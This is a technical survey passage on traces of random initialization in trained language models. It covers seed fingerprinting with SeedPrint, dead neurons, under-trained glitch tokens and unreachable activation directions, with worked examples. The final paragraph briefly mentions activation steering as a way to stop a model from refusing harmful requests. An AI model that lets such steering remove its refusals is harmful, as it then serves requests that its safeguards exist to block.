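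Attention strengthens the shared component. In an untrained model, each position attends about equally to all earlier positions, so attention roughly averages their vectors. Averaging $T$ vectors keeps the shared part and divides the squared length of the unrelated parts by $T$. The similarity between two sequences rises from $1/\pi$ to

$$\frac{1/\pi}{1/\pi + (1 - 1/\pi)/T} = \frac{T}{T + \pi - 1},$$

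which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. In more realistic models with 12 layers, the average similarity was 0.25 with only fully connected blocks, about 0.0001 with only attention and 0.46 with both.

The output layer then compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token. When the final vectors all lean in a shared direction, the model tends to predict the same few tokens. In 76 of 100 untrained models, the token whose stored vector best matched that direction was also the one predicted most often.

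The effect is much weaker in some architectures. In small models built like Llama 2, the most often predicted token made up only 0.06 to 0.09 percent of predictions, and which token it was changed with the length of the input. Those percentages are far above an even spread across the vocabulary, but too small to be a strong bias toward one token.

Li and colleagues connect averaging in attention to another pattern in trained language models, the *attention sink*, in which many attention heads put much of their attention on the first token. At initialization, the output at position $i$ averages $i$ vectors, so its variance falls as $1/i$ and is largest at the first position. Multiplying the output by $\sqrt{i/T}$, where $T$ is the maximum length, nearly eliminated attention sinks in a small trained model without clearly harming its predictions. This is weak evidence for a lasting effect of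 the initial weights, however, because the multiplication stayed throughout training. The unequal variance also comes from the architecture and is the same for every seed.

### Recognizing a model by its starting weights

Training replaces most of the initial token preferences. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the probabilities of the initially favoured tokens varied across 10,000 random inputs, before and after training. The rank correlation between the two, averaged over tokens, was about 0.006. Chance alone produces correlations of about that size for a single token with this many inputs, so the pattern is visible only after averaging over many tokens. During training, the average fell and then levelled off slightly above the value for unrelated models.

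The method in *SeedPrints*, which Li and colleagues call SeedPrint, turns this faint similarity into a test of whether two models share an origin:

1. Feed both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of token embeddings.
2. For each model, find the entries of the final hidden vector with the highest average values, and keep those that appear on both lists. The 2025 version uses the lowest averages instead.
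3. For each remaining entry, calculate the rank correlation between the two models' values across the inputs.
4. Compare these correlations with ones from two unrelated matrices of random numbers. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a shared origin.

SeedPrint can therefore identify a seed only if someone has the untrained model that the seed produces, or another model trained from it. It cannot calculate the seed from the trained weights.

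Li and colleagues tested 12-layer models trained on about 10 billion tokens from four seeds. Comparing each trained model with its own starting point gave p-values from 0.0000000004 to 0.003. Comparing trained models with the starting points of other seeds gave p-values of at least 0.035, even though all the models had seen the same text in the same order. These results are good evidence that a trace of the individual random initialization remains after a short pretraining run. The exact p-values are less trustworthy, because the test treats the entries of the hidden vector as independent, and they may be correlated. The tests also included too few pairs from different seeds to establish how often the method gives a false match.

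A small p-value doesn't mean the effect is large. Tong and colleagues describe the biases as "weak in magnitude" in the abstract of the 2026 conference version. A network's initialization can be much easier to recognize if the weights are available. For example, the unused embedding rows in Pythia-160M kept almost exactly their initial direction.

The tests on large public models mostly don't show whether a model's random starting weights are still detectable. SeedPrint matched Llama-2-7B with models that other developers had trained further from it, including Code Llama, which was trained on another 500 billion tokens. Those models inherit everything that Llama 2 learned, so they could match for that reason alone. The same applies to the 58 public models that Tong and colleagues used to compare fingerprinting methods. SeedPrint performed almost perfectly on them, but so did two simpler weight-based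 methods that couldn't tell seeds apart in the small models. The conference version adds tests along large-scale pretraining runs, and Tong and colleagues report that SeedPrint remained robust. A limited search found no independent replication that compares a large public model with its own random starting weights.

### Whether different starts lead to the same outputs

A trained model can still faintly resemble its initial weights while becoming more like models that started from different ones. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, studied the similarity between models that start differently. They trained three models with 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. Each model then continued a million snippets of web text, and they trained a classifier to predict which model had written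 each text.

The classifier was right 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. It would get about the same score by recognizing the source of one text in ten and guessing on the rest. Initialization therefore affected what the models wrote, but only slightly. When the order of the training data differed as well, accuracy rose to 46.1 percent. The classifier reached 85 percent on six public models from different developers, where guessing would give 16.7 percent.

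Suzuki and colleagues then extended training to 1 trillion tokens and tested the models at six points from 10 billion tokens onwards. Models with different initial weights became harder to tell apart, as did models that had seen the data in different orders. The researchers attribute this to all the models coming to reflect the same data. Weight decay was also shrinking what remained of the initial weights. Assuming the published settings and AdamW's form of decay, the initial values would shrink to about half their size after 100 billion tokens, and to about 0.2 percent after 1 trillion if the longer run used the same settings. The experiment cannot separate this loss from the effect of learning the same data.

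These results are consistent with SeedPrint's. SeedPrint compares a model with its own initialization, while the classifier compares models trained from different initializations. SeedPrint also uses random vectors as inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, so training does little to make the models respond to them alike. The classifier is given ordinary text, which the models are trained to imitate. Finally, a statistical test that pools many tiny correlations can detect a similarity far too weak for a reader to notice in the output.

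The findings would conflict only if the trace of the initialization were claimed never to fade. The 2025 SeedPrints experiments cannot settle whether it fades, because their from-scratch models stopped training at about 10 billion tokens, where Suzuki and colleagues' measurements of longer runs begin. Running SeedPrint on those longer runs would help. Subtracting $rW_0$ from the trained weights and repeating the test would show whether the resemblance comes from leftover initial weights or from the path training took.

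Public models offer some indirect evidence that shared training data can make outputs similar without shared weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the 20 most likely next tokens of 32 models on 250 prompts. Pythia models of different sizes, which share their training data but no weights, had an average overlap of 0.48. Unrelated models had an overlap of 0.22, and three models with extensive further training had an overlap of 0.39 with the models they came from. But one ordinary fine-tuned model had an overlap of 0.81 with its base, so shared data doesn't always matter more than shared weights.

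The similarity between two of the Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, did not rise steadily either. After correction for tokens that are common everywhere, it reached 0.43 by step 8,000 and then fell to 0.34 by the end of training. The larger model may have learned things that the smaller one could not.

Models can also produce similar outputs without having similar weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same data set, but with different initial random weights and data orders. Statistical tests for a shared origin found no sign of one at any of four checkpoints, the last after 18 billion tokens, which is a small fraction of a normal pretraining run for a model of this size.

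## Neurons and token embeddings that are never active

A neuron that outputs zero on every training example receives no gradient, so the training data no longer changes its weights. The input embedding of a token that never occurs in the training data also receives no gradient. Weight decay can still shrink these weights, but how much of the initialization they contain depends mainly on when they became inactive.

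### How a ReLU neuron dies

A hidden ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $u$ computes

$$z = w \cdot a + b, \qquad h = \max(0, z),$$

and adds $h\,u$ to the sums of the next layer. If $\varepsilon$ is the error vector of those sums, the gradients for one example are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = [z > 0]\,(\varepsilon \cdot u)\, a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = h\, \varepsilon,$$

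where $[z > 0]$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ is negative on every example, both gradients are always zero, and so is the gradient of the bias. The neuron is then dead.

One large gradient step can make a neuron permanently inactive. Take a ReLU neuron with a single input between 0 and 1, an incoming weight of 0.4, a bias of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2. For the input 1, it outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 1. If the target is 0 and the learning rate is 0.3, a gradient step on half the squared error changes the incoming weight to $-0.2$, the bias to $-0.5$ and the outgoing weight to 1.85. The pre-activation $z$ is then between $-0.7$ and $-0.5$ for every possible input, so gradient descent never changes these three values again. With momentum or Adam, they would still change slightly while the running averages of earlier gradients decayed.

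The values that remain here are the initial ones plus a single update. A neuron that dies late in training keeps partly or mostly learned weights, and only one that was dead from the start keeps purely random ones. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) studied image classifiers and a simplified model of a single neuron, and concluded that units can die however the weights are initialized.

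### Weight decay and revival

After a neuron dies, AdamW's weight decay multiplies its weights by a shrinkage factor at each remaining step. If the bias decays as well, $w \cdot a + b$ shrinks by the same factor and stays negative, so decay alone cannot revive the neuron.

Many developers exempt biases from weight decay, so the sign of $z$ can change as the weights shrink. Suppose that $w \cdot a$ ranges from $-3$ to $-1$ over the data and the bias is 0.5. The neuron is dead because $z$ is at most $-0.5$. Once decay has more than halved the incoming weights, $z$ becomes positive on some examples and the neuron starts learning again. If the bias were negative, the neuron would stay dead as its weights decayed toward zero.

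Changes in earlier layers can also revive a neuron. If $z = 0.4a - 0.5$ and the input $a$ never exceeds 1, the neuron is dead. If training then changes the previous layer so that $a$ sometimes reaches 1.5, $z$ becomes 0.1 on those examples and the neuron receives gradients again. Its outgoing weights immediately affect the next layer again, with whatever values they still have. The same kind of change can kill a live neuron. A neuron in the first layer can't be revived this way, because its inputs are the data themselves.

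### GELU and gated units

Most current language models don't use a plain ReLU. GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and SiLU computes $z/(1 + e^{-z})$. For negative $z$, both give small negative numbers that approach zero:

| $z$ | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-3$ | 0 | $-0.004$ | $-0.14$ |
| $-10$ | 0 | about $-10^{-22}$ | $-0.0005$ |

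These neurons do not strictly die, because their slopes are almost never exactly zero. Whether they can still learn in practice depends on the optimizer. Adam divides out the size of a gradient unless it is smaller than the constant in Adam's denominator, typically $10^{-8}$. A SiLU neuron with an input of $-10$ can therefore keep learning at nearly full speed, while a GELU neuron with the same input is effectively dead.

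A gated unit multiplies two sums, one of which first passes through an activation function:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot a)\,(v \cdot a).$$

Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 use this design, according to *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025). A neuron's output can be tiny because either factor is tiny, but its weights generally still receive some gradient. If a ReLU replaces the SiLU and the gate's output is always zero, $g$, $v$ and the outgoing weights receive no gradient.

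In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) compared SiLU and ReLU gates in models with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 gated units per layer. Every unit had a nonzero output on every token with SiLU, but only 911 did on average with ReLU. Exact zeros also occur in some current architectures without a ReLU gate, such as the Nemotron-3 design that *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts, which squares the output of a ReLU.

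### Dead neurons in language models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis looked for dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded activations on over 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, mathematics problems and legal texts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never fired. Larger models generally had more dead neurons, and nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network.

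Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent a limited number of simple patterns, such as individual words, and have more than enough neurons to do so. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons each responded to a small group of tokens, usually variants of one word. Such a neuron would look dead if those tokens were missing from the sample. Other neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of content, and would also look dead in a test that skipped those positions.

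The training method strongly affects how many neurons die. Cetin and colleagues added a penalty on the size of activations to make their models faster. At the strength they recommend, more than 30 percent of neurons were dead on average across layers, and most had died within the first 1,000 of 30,000 training steps. If those neurons stayed dead from then on, weight decay would have shrunk their weights to about 21 to 24 percent of their size at the time of death. This estimate uses the published decay settings and assumes that the learning rate fell to between zero and a tenth of its peak.

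Cetin and colleagues then tried to keep neurons alive by partly reinitializing them. After each step, they multiplied the gate weights of every dead neuron by 0.9 and added a tenth of a fresh random draw. This almost eliminated dead neurons without making the activations less sparse. It also replaces the randomness left in the old weights with new randomness. After 50 such steps, only 0.5 percent of a neuron's old gate weights would remain, but the added noise would have a standard deviation about 23 percent as large as that of the initial weights.

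Gated models without exact zeros can still contain neurons that barely function. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these to the optimizer Muon. The matrix of incoming weights usually has more rows (neurons) than columns (inputs). If the momentum matrix has the rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.01, 0)$, Muon hardly changes it by setting both singular values to 1, so the third neuron's weights move only a hundredth as far as the others'. Adam would largely remove this difference. A neuron that contributes little gets small gradients, so Muon gives it small updates and its contribution stays small. If the matrix is square and all its singular values reach 1, Muon gives every row an update of the same length.

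Dewulf and colleagues examined two public models trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its activations were below 5 percent of the layer's median and its share of Muon's update was below 1 percent of the average.

| Model | Test for a dead neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B, Voita and colleagues | Output of zero on over 20 million tokens | More than 70% in some early layers |
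| 1.5-billion-parameter model with an activation penalty, Cetin and colleagues | Output of zero throughout a training step of about 1 million tokens | More than 30% on average |
| Rnj-1, Dewulf and colleagues | Very small activations and updates | About 5,630 of 524,288, mostly in early layers |
| Laguna-XS.2, Dewulf and colleagues | Very small activations and updates | About 2,340 of 8,192 in the first layer |

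The percentages are not directly comparable because the tests differ. In Rnj-1, almost exactly the same neurons were inactive on web text, code and mathematics, so they probably don't specialize in one of those subjects. But Dewulf and colleagues call these results preliminary, since they had only the finished models and could not follow the updates through training. If the neurons received tiny updates from early on, their weights should be mostly early values shrunk by decay. Nobody appears to have checked this against the initial weights of either model.

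*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in networks learning to play Atari games by trial and error, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily throughout training. It calls a neuron dormant if its average activation, divided by the average for its layer, is at or below a chosen threshold. Dewulf and colleagues built on such activation-based definitions but added the condition on updates.

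### What silence on a sample shows

All these studies test neurons on a sample of inputs. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) uses a stricter definition, under which a neuron is dead only if it is inactive over the network's entire input domain. Testing a sample cannot establish that, but it can put an upper bound on how often the neuron fires.

If a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the probability that it stays silent on $N$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest rate that is still compatible with silence at 95 percent confidence:

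$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

For 10 million tokens, the bound is 0.0000003, or one token in 3.3 million. A neuron that fired at that rate would still fire about 300,000 times in a training run of a trillion tokens, enough for it to learn something.

The bound is weaker when tokens are not independent, as in ordinary text. Suppose the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a neuron responds to a technical term that appears 100 times in any document that uses it. The sample then provides only 10,000 independent chances to find the term. If the neuron never fires, the term could still appear in up to 0.03 percent of documents. The neuron could therefore fire on up to 0.003 percent of all tokens, which is 100 times the bound for independent tokens.

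Testing many neurons at once also requires a looser bound. If 100,000 neurons all fired at a rate of exactly $3/N$, about 5,000 would stay silent by chance. The bound has to rise to about $14.5/N$ for 95 percent confidence that no silent neuron fires more often than that. Even a very large sample can't show whether a neuron fires on kinds of input that the sample doesn't include, such as text in another language.

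*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) identified neurons that were always off or always on across the 60,000 MNIST training images. Only 1.16 percent of these neurons changed state on any of the 10,000 test images. If they had all changed state as often as the $3/N$ bound allows, about 39 percent would have done so. Most of them must therefore change state far less often than the bound allows, or never.

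### Proving that a neuron never fires

Showing that a neuron's largest possible $z$ over a region of inputs is negative proves that the neuron is dead on that whole region. For a first-layer neuron whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, this maximum is the bias plus the sum of the positive weights.

It is harder to tell whether a neuron in a deeper layer is dead, because its inputs depend on one another. Let $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and let two hidden neurons compute $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 1 - x)$. A neuron in the next layer receives $z = h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$. Each hidden neuron can reach 1, so treating them as independent gives a maximum of 0.5 for $z$. But $h_1 + h_2$ is always 1, so $z$ is always $-0.5$ and the neuron is dead.

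Mixed-integer linear programming takes such dependencies into account. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, describe each ReLU by linear constraints and a switch $s$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$z = h - \bar h, \qquad 0 \le h \le H s, \qquad 0 \le \bar h \le \bar H (1 - s).$$

$H$ and $\bar H$ are constant upper bounds on $h$ and $\bar h$. With $s = 1$, $\bar h$ must be 0, so $h = z$. With $s = 0$, $h$ must be 0, so $z$ is zero or negative. The solver then maximizes the neuron's $z$ over the inputs. It can stop before finding the exact maximum, because a negative upper bound on $z$ proves that the neuron is dead, and a single input with positive $z$ proves that it isn't.

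They tested networks with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, allowing every pixel to take any value from 0 to 1. Some networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes each weight toward zero at a constant speed. Each row for width 100 averages 31 networks:

| L1 penalty | Accuracy | Dead in first layer | Dead in second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 |
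| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 |

The proofs took about 28 seconds per network at width 25 and six to eight minutes at width 100.

Leftover initial weights may partly explain why the networks without a penalty had no provably dead neurons. The input region includes images of pure noise, in which the 65 pixels that are black in every MNIST image can be nonzero. If the weights on those pixels kept their random starting values, the positive ones would add about 1.3 to the maximum $z$ of a typical first-layer neuron. A neuron could then be inactive on every digit and still activate on noise. An L1 penalty of 0.0001 would remove most of these weights within about six passes through the data. It also makes the other incoming weights very small compared with the bias, so the dead neurons it produces keep hardly any of their initialization.

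Serra and colleagues' 2021 method runs a single search instead of solving a separate problem for each neuron. The solver repeatedly looks for inputs that put neurons into states not yet seen, and stops when it can prove that no such input exists. On MNIST networks, this was typically 83 times faster than the earlier method. The experiments had a three-hour limit and included networks of up to five layers of 100 neurons and two layers of 800, although many runs at the largest sizes timed out. Newer solvers may handle larger networks, but Rnj-1 has more than 300 times as many neurons as the larger of these. Language models also contain attention and normalization, which the ReLU constraints don't describe.

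Normalization can make it simple to prove that a ReLU neuron is dead on every input. If it fixes the length of the incoming vector at $\sqrt{n}$, the pre-activation $z$ is at most $\lVert w \rVert \sqrt{n} + b$, so the neuron is dead if this bound is negative. With 2,048 inputs and weights of typical size 0.02, the bias would have to be below $-41$, so the test is almost useless for ordinary neurons. If weight decay had shrunk a dead neuron's weights to 1 percent of that size, a bias below $-0.41$ would be enough.

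### Tokens that never occur in training

Developers usually build a language model's vocabulary before training the model, often from different text. Some tokens then occur rarely or never in the training data. If a token never occurs, only weight decay changes its input embedding.

Output embeddings, by contrast, are trained even for tokens that never occur. At each position, the output layer compares the final vector $x$ with an output embedding for every token. With cross-entropy loss, the error for a token that never occurs is its predicted probability $p$, because it is never the correct token, so the gradient for its output embedding is $p\,x$. Training therefore pushes the output embeddings of all such tokens away from the model's typical final vector, and they end up pointing in a similar direction even though they started at unrelated random values.

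Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used both effects to find under-trained tokens. In models with separate input and output embeddings, they looked for input embeddings with small norms. In models with tied embeddings, which use one matrix for both input and output, the output gradient changes even the embeddings of tokens that never occur in the input, so the norm is a less reliable sign of under-training. For these models, they measured how similar each embedding was to the average embedding of tokens known to be unused.

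"Fishing for Magikarp" tested the 2 percent of tokens that its indicators ranked as most likely to be undertrained by prompting the model to repeat them. A token was confirmed as undertrained if the model never gave it a probability of 1 percent or more. In OLMo v1.7, this procedure found more than 90 percent of the tokens that failed in a test of the whole vocabulary. The indicators also correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data, which are public.

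The number of under-trained tokens depends heavily on how well the vocabulary matches the training data. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B built its vocabulary from the model's training data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7, which has the same vocabulary but different training data, had 178. Across models, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. A single document can be enough to create an under-trained token. For example, several long tokens in StarCoder2's vocabulary came from a file that demonstrated the maximum length of variable names in Java.

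How small an unused embedding becomes depends on weight decay. OLMo v1 did not decay its embeddings, so their norms could not be used to identify unused tokens. OLMo v1.7 did, and the norms of its unused embeddings are close to zero. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, these norms are low but clearly above zero. Land and Bartolo attribute this to software that decays only the weights used in a given step. But Tang and colleagues found that the padding rows of Pythia-160M shrank even though no token uses them, which conflicts with that explanation. Ordinary decay could explain the norms in the larger model that Land and Bartolo tested, Pythia-6.9B, because even with a weight decay of 0.1, its unused embeddings would have kept 39 percent of their initial values.

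Under-trained tokens are called glitch tokens when they cause the model to produce garbled or false text, which may happen when they appear in a prompt because the model never learned to interpret their vectors. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two other ways of finding them. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of similar embeddings, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain. *MUTANT* (2025) reduced the number of glitch tokens by filling the last tenth of the vocabulary with multi-word expressions instead of more word fragments. Far fewer embeddings then ended up close to those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs glitch tokens in finished models by changing how the text is split, without changing the faulty embeddings.

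Showing that a token is never used is much easier than proving that a neuron is dead. Land and Bartolo converted each token to text and then split that text into tokens again. If this did not return the original token, they classed it as unreachable, meaning that ordinary text never produces it. Cohere's Command R models had over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all clearly untrained. OLMo had over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, but many had occurred in its training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in the software that splits the text. The embeddings of the tokens that occurred in training contain learned values that the model no longer uses on ordinary text.

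## Activation directions that earlier layers cannot produce

A weight can have no effect even when every neuron around it is active, because weights act on combinations of inputs and some combinations may never vary. If two inputs of a neuron are always equal, only the sum of their weights matters. When the earlier layers guarantee this equality for every possible input to the network, and it isn't just a coincidence of the training data, the difference between the two inputs is an *unreachable direction*.

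### Linear bottlenecks

Suppose a layer computes two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a linear map with no activation function turns them into the three inputs of the next layer, $(h_1,\ h_2,\ h_1 + h_2)$. The inner product of this vector with $(1, 1, -1)$ is always zero. A neuron with weights $(0.5, 0.2, -0.2)$ therefore has a useless component:

$$(0.5, 0.2, -0.2) = (0.2, -0.1, 0.1) + 0.3\,(1, 1, -1).$$

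The neuron's sum is $0.3\,h_1$ with or without the second part. If the linear map also has a bias that adds 0.5 to the third number, the inner product is always $-0.5$ and the second part contributes a constant $-0.15$. Adding $-0.15$ to the neuron's own bias would have the same effect.

A linear map from $k$ numbers to a larger number $n$ leaves at least $n - k$ unreachable directions. Every attention head in a transformer contains such a map. The head computes a short value vector at each position, averages these vectors over positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to restore the full width. In a model of width 4,096 with 32 heads, the value vectors have 128 entries, so a single head's output cannot vary along at least 3,968 directions.

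Later layers receive the residual stream, which is the sum of the token embeddings and the outputs of all earlier blocks, rather than one head's output by itself. *Subspace Networks* (2025) shows that, apart from the embeddings, the stream stays in the combined span of the earlier output matrices. The 32 heads of one layer could together cover all 4,096 dimensions, and the fully connected blocks and embeddings also contribute. A direction of the stream would normally be unreachable only if all of these missed it.

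### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Many transformers normalize the stream before passing it to each block. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, $g$ and $b$ are a learned gain and bias, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Subtracting the mean makes the entries sum to zero, which removes the component of $x$ along $\mathbf{1}$ (*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, 2023).

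The gain then changes which direction is missing. For $x = (1, 2, 6)$, subtracting the mean gives $(-2, -1, 3)$. This example omits the division because it rescales all three entries equally. A gain of $(1, 2, 4)$ turns the vector into $(-2, -2, 12)$. Its entries sum to 8, so its all-ones component is no longer zero, but its inner product with $(1, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{4})$, the reciprocals of the gains, is $-2 - 1 + 3 = 0$.

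Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, shows that if no gain $g_n$ is zero, the direction missing from LayerNorm's output is the vector of reciprocals $1/g_n$. The output's inner product with this vector is the constant $\sum_n b_n/g_n$, where $b_n$ are the biases, or zero if there is no bias. If some gains are zero, the missing directions are the corresponding coordinates, each of which always equals its bias.

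A matrix that receives LayerNorm's output therefore has one useless component per row. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 4,096 of about 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

RMSNorm, which Llama and OLMo 2 use, divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, without subtracting the mean or adding a bias. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), its outputs lie on an ellipsoid centred at the origin. This ellipsoid has a point in every direction from the origin, so RMSNorm makes no direction unreachable unless a gain is zero. It does restrict length, so almost all vectors are still impossible outputs. Before the gain is applied, every output has length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates.

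### Nonlinear layers

In a nonlinear layer, a weight direction can be useful even if no activation vector ever points along it. Let two units compute

$$h = (\text{ReLU}(x),\ \text{ReLU}(-x)).$$

For $x = 3$ the activation is $(3, 0)$, and for $x = -2$ it is $(0, 2)$. At least one unit is always zero, so no vector with two nonzero entries, such as $(1, 1)$, ever occurs. But the vectors that do occur span the plane, and the directions $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ both carry information. A neuron with weights $(1, -1)$ computes $x$, and one with weights $(1, 1)$ computes $|x|$. Without the ReLUs, the two units would be $x$ and $-x$, and a neuron with weights $(1, 1)$ would always output zero.

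The same happens on a larger scale in a transformer's fully connected blocks, which widen the stream, apply a nonlinear function and narrow the result again. If a linear map takes a stream of width 768 to 3,072 hidden neurons, the neurons' sums have at least 2,304 unreachable directions, but their outputs after the nonlinear function usually have none.

Three neurons with a single input are enough to show why. Let them compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$, $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x - 2)$. For $x = 1$, 2 and 3, the activations are

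$$(1, 0, 0), \qquad (2, 1, 0), \qquad (3, 2, 1),$$

which span all three dimensions, although the possible activations form only a bent line. Each neuron's output has a kink at a different value of $x$, and the other neurons cannot cancel it.

Unreachable directions remain if the weights have a special structure. Take six units that compute the ReLU of $x$, $-x$, $y$, $-y$, $x + y$ and $-(x + y)$. Since $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$, the differences within the three pairs are $x$, $y$ and $x + y$. The first two minus the third is zero for every input, so the activations never have a component along $(1, -1, 1, -1, -1, 1)$. The same direction is unreachable with GELU, since $\text{GELU}(z) - \text{GELU}(-z) = z$.

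*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) provides evidence that hidden layers in trained models span more dimensions than the stream that feeds them. Jha and Reagen trained Llama-style models with up to 250 million parameters and varied the width of the hidden layers. In one model with a stream of width 768 and 5,376 hidden units per layer, the hidden activations had a typical effective rank of 1,521. Effective rank never exceeds the number of dimensions spanned, so these activations typically spanned more than the 768 dimensions that a linear layer could have reached.

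### Three kinds of free parameters

An unreachable direction lets someone change weights without changing the network's outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three internal structures that allow such changes. They derive these structures mainly for fully connected networks and don't expect the list to be complete.

If some linear combination of a layer's activations is zero on all the data, each neuron in the next layer can add any multiple of that combination's coefficients to its weights without changing its output on that data. Each such dependence therefore gives every neuron in the next layer one free parameter. In the three-input example, the weights $(0.5, 0.2, -0.2)$, $(0.2, -0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.3, 0, 0)$ all give $0.3\,h_1$, but someone reading the weights would probably describe three different neurons.

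Exact dependence is rare in real activations, but approximate dependence is common. If activations along a direction are typically about 0.001 in size, changing a neuron's weights by 1 along that direction changes its sum by about 0.001. If the output changes by about as much as the sum, the squared change in the output is about one millionth.

Activations can vary along a direction without affecting later layers' computations. In a transformer that applies LayerNorm before every block and before the output layer, adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream doesn't change the model's output, because each LayerNorm subtracts that number again. The part of a block's output matrix that writes along the all-ones direction can therefore change without affecting the model's output.

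The freedom is exact in this example, but dependent gradients don't guarantee exact freedom. Suppose the output contains the term $(z_1 - z_2)^2$ and $z_1 = z_2$ on all the data. The term's gradient is then zero on the data, but any weight change that makes $z_1$ and $z_2$ differ there increases the term.

**Neurons that fire on the same inputs.** If two ReLU neurons are always on together and off together, the ReLUs act as a single switch with a linear map inside. Let the neurons' sums be $z_1$ and $z_2$ and their outgoing weights $u_1$ and $u_2$. Replacing $z_2$ with $z_1 + z_2$ and $u_1$ with $u_1 - u_2$ leaves the output unchanged:

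$$(u_1 - u_2)\,z_1 + u_2\,(z_1 + z_2) = u_1 z_1 + u_2 z_2.$$

The new sum is positive exactly when both old ones are, so the switch still works. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom, which can amount to 32,768 parameters for two heads with 128-entry value vectors.

Unlike in the earlier cases, all the weights of these synchronized neurons may carry signal. Deleting one of these weights could damage the network, even though its exact value is partly arbitrary.

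### Which activations inputs can produce

A network's input could be any vector of numbers or only a sequence of tokens, and the choice changes which activations are possible. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study the first case. A function is surjective if it can produce every possible output. They prove this for a residual block with normalization at its input,

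$$g(x) = x + f(\text{LN}(x)),$$

where $f$ can be any continuous function, such as attention or a fully connected network.

The proof relies on LayerNorm's outputs having limited length, so that $f(\text{LN}(x))$ also stays within some distance $M$ of zero. To produce a target $y$, the input must satisfy

$$x = y - f(\text{LN}(x)).$$

The right-hand side maps a large enough ball around zero into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map of this kind has at least one fixed point, which is the required input. Since a composition of surjective functions is surjective, a stack of such blocks can produce any vector at every position. The same argument works for RMSNorm.

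The residual stream of such a model therefore has no unreachable directions if the input vectors can be chosen freely. The theorem does not apply to every layer inside a block. LayerNorm's output still lacks one direction, and Jiang and Haghtalab prove that fully connected networks with ReLU or GELU can fail to be surjective without the residual connection. For example, if all the weights leading from ReLU activations to one output are positive, that output can never fall below its bias. This failure does not create an unreachable direction, because the output can still vary above the bias.

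To test their theorem, Jiang and Haghtalab used gradient descent to search for input vectors that would make GPT-2 produce each of 45 chosen texts. Twenty were sentences from 2025 news articles and 25 were strings of random words. The search succeeded for all 45. But the vectors it found need not match the embeddings of any tokens, and the theorem does not cover ordinary prompts.

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to stop it from refusing harmful requests. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the steered activation. The result assumes random initial weights and a smooth activation function such as GELU, and it still holds after a finite number of gradient descent steps.

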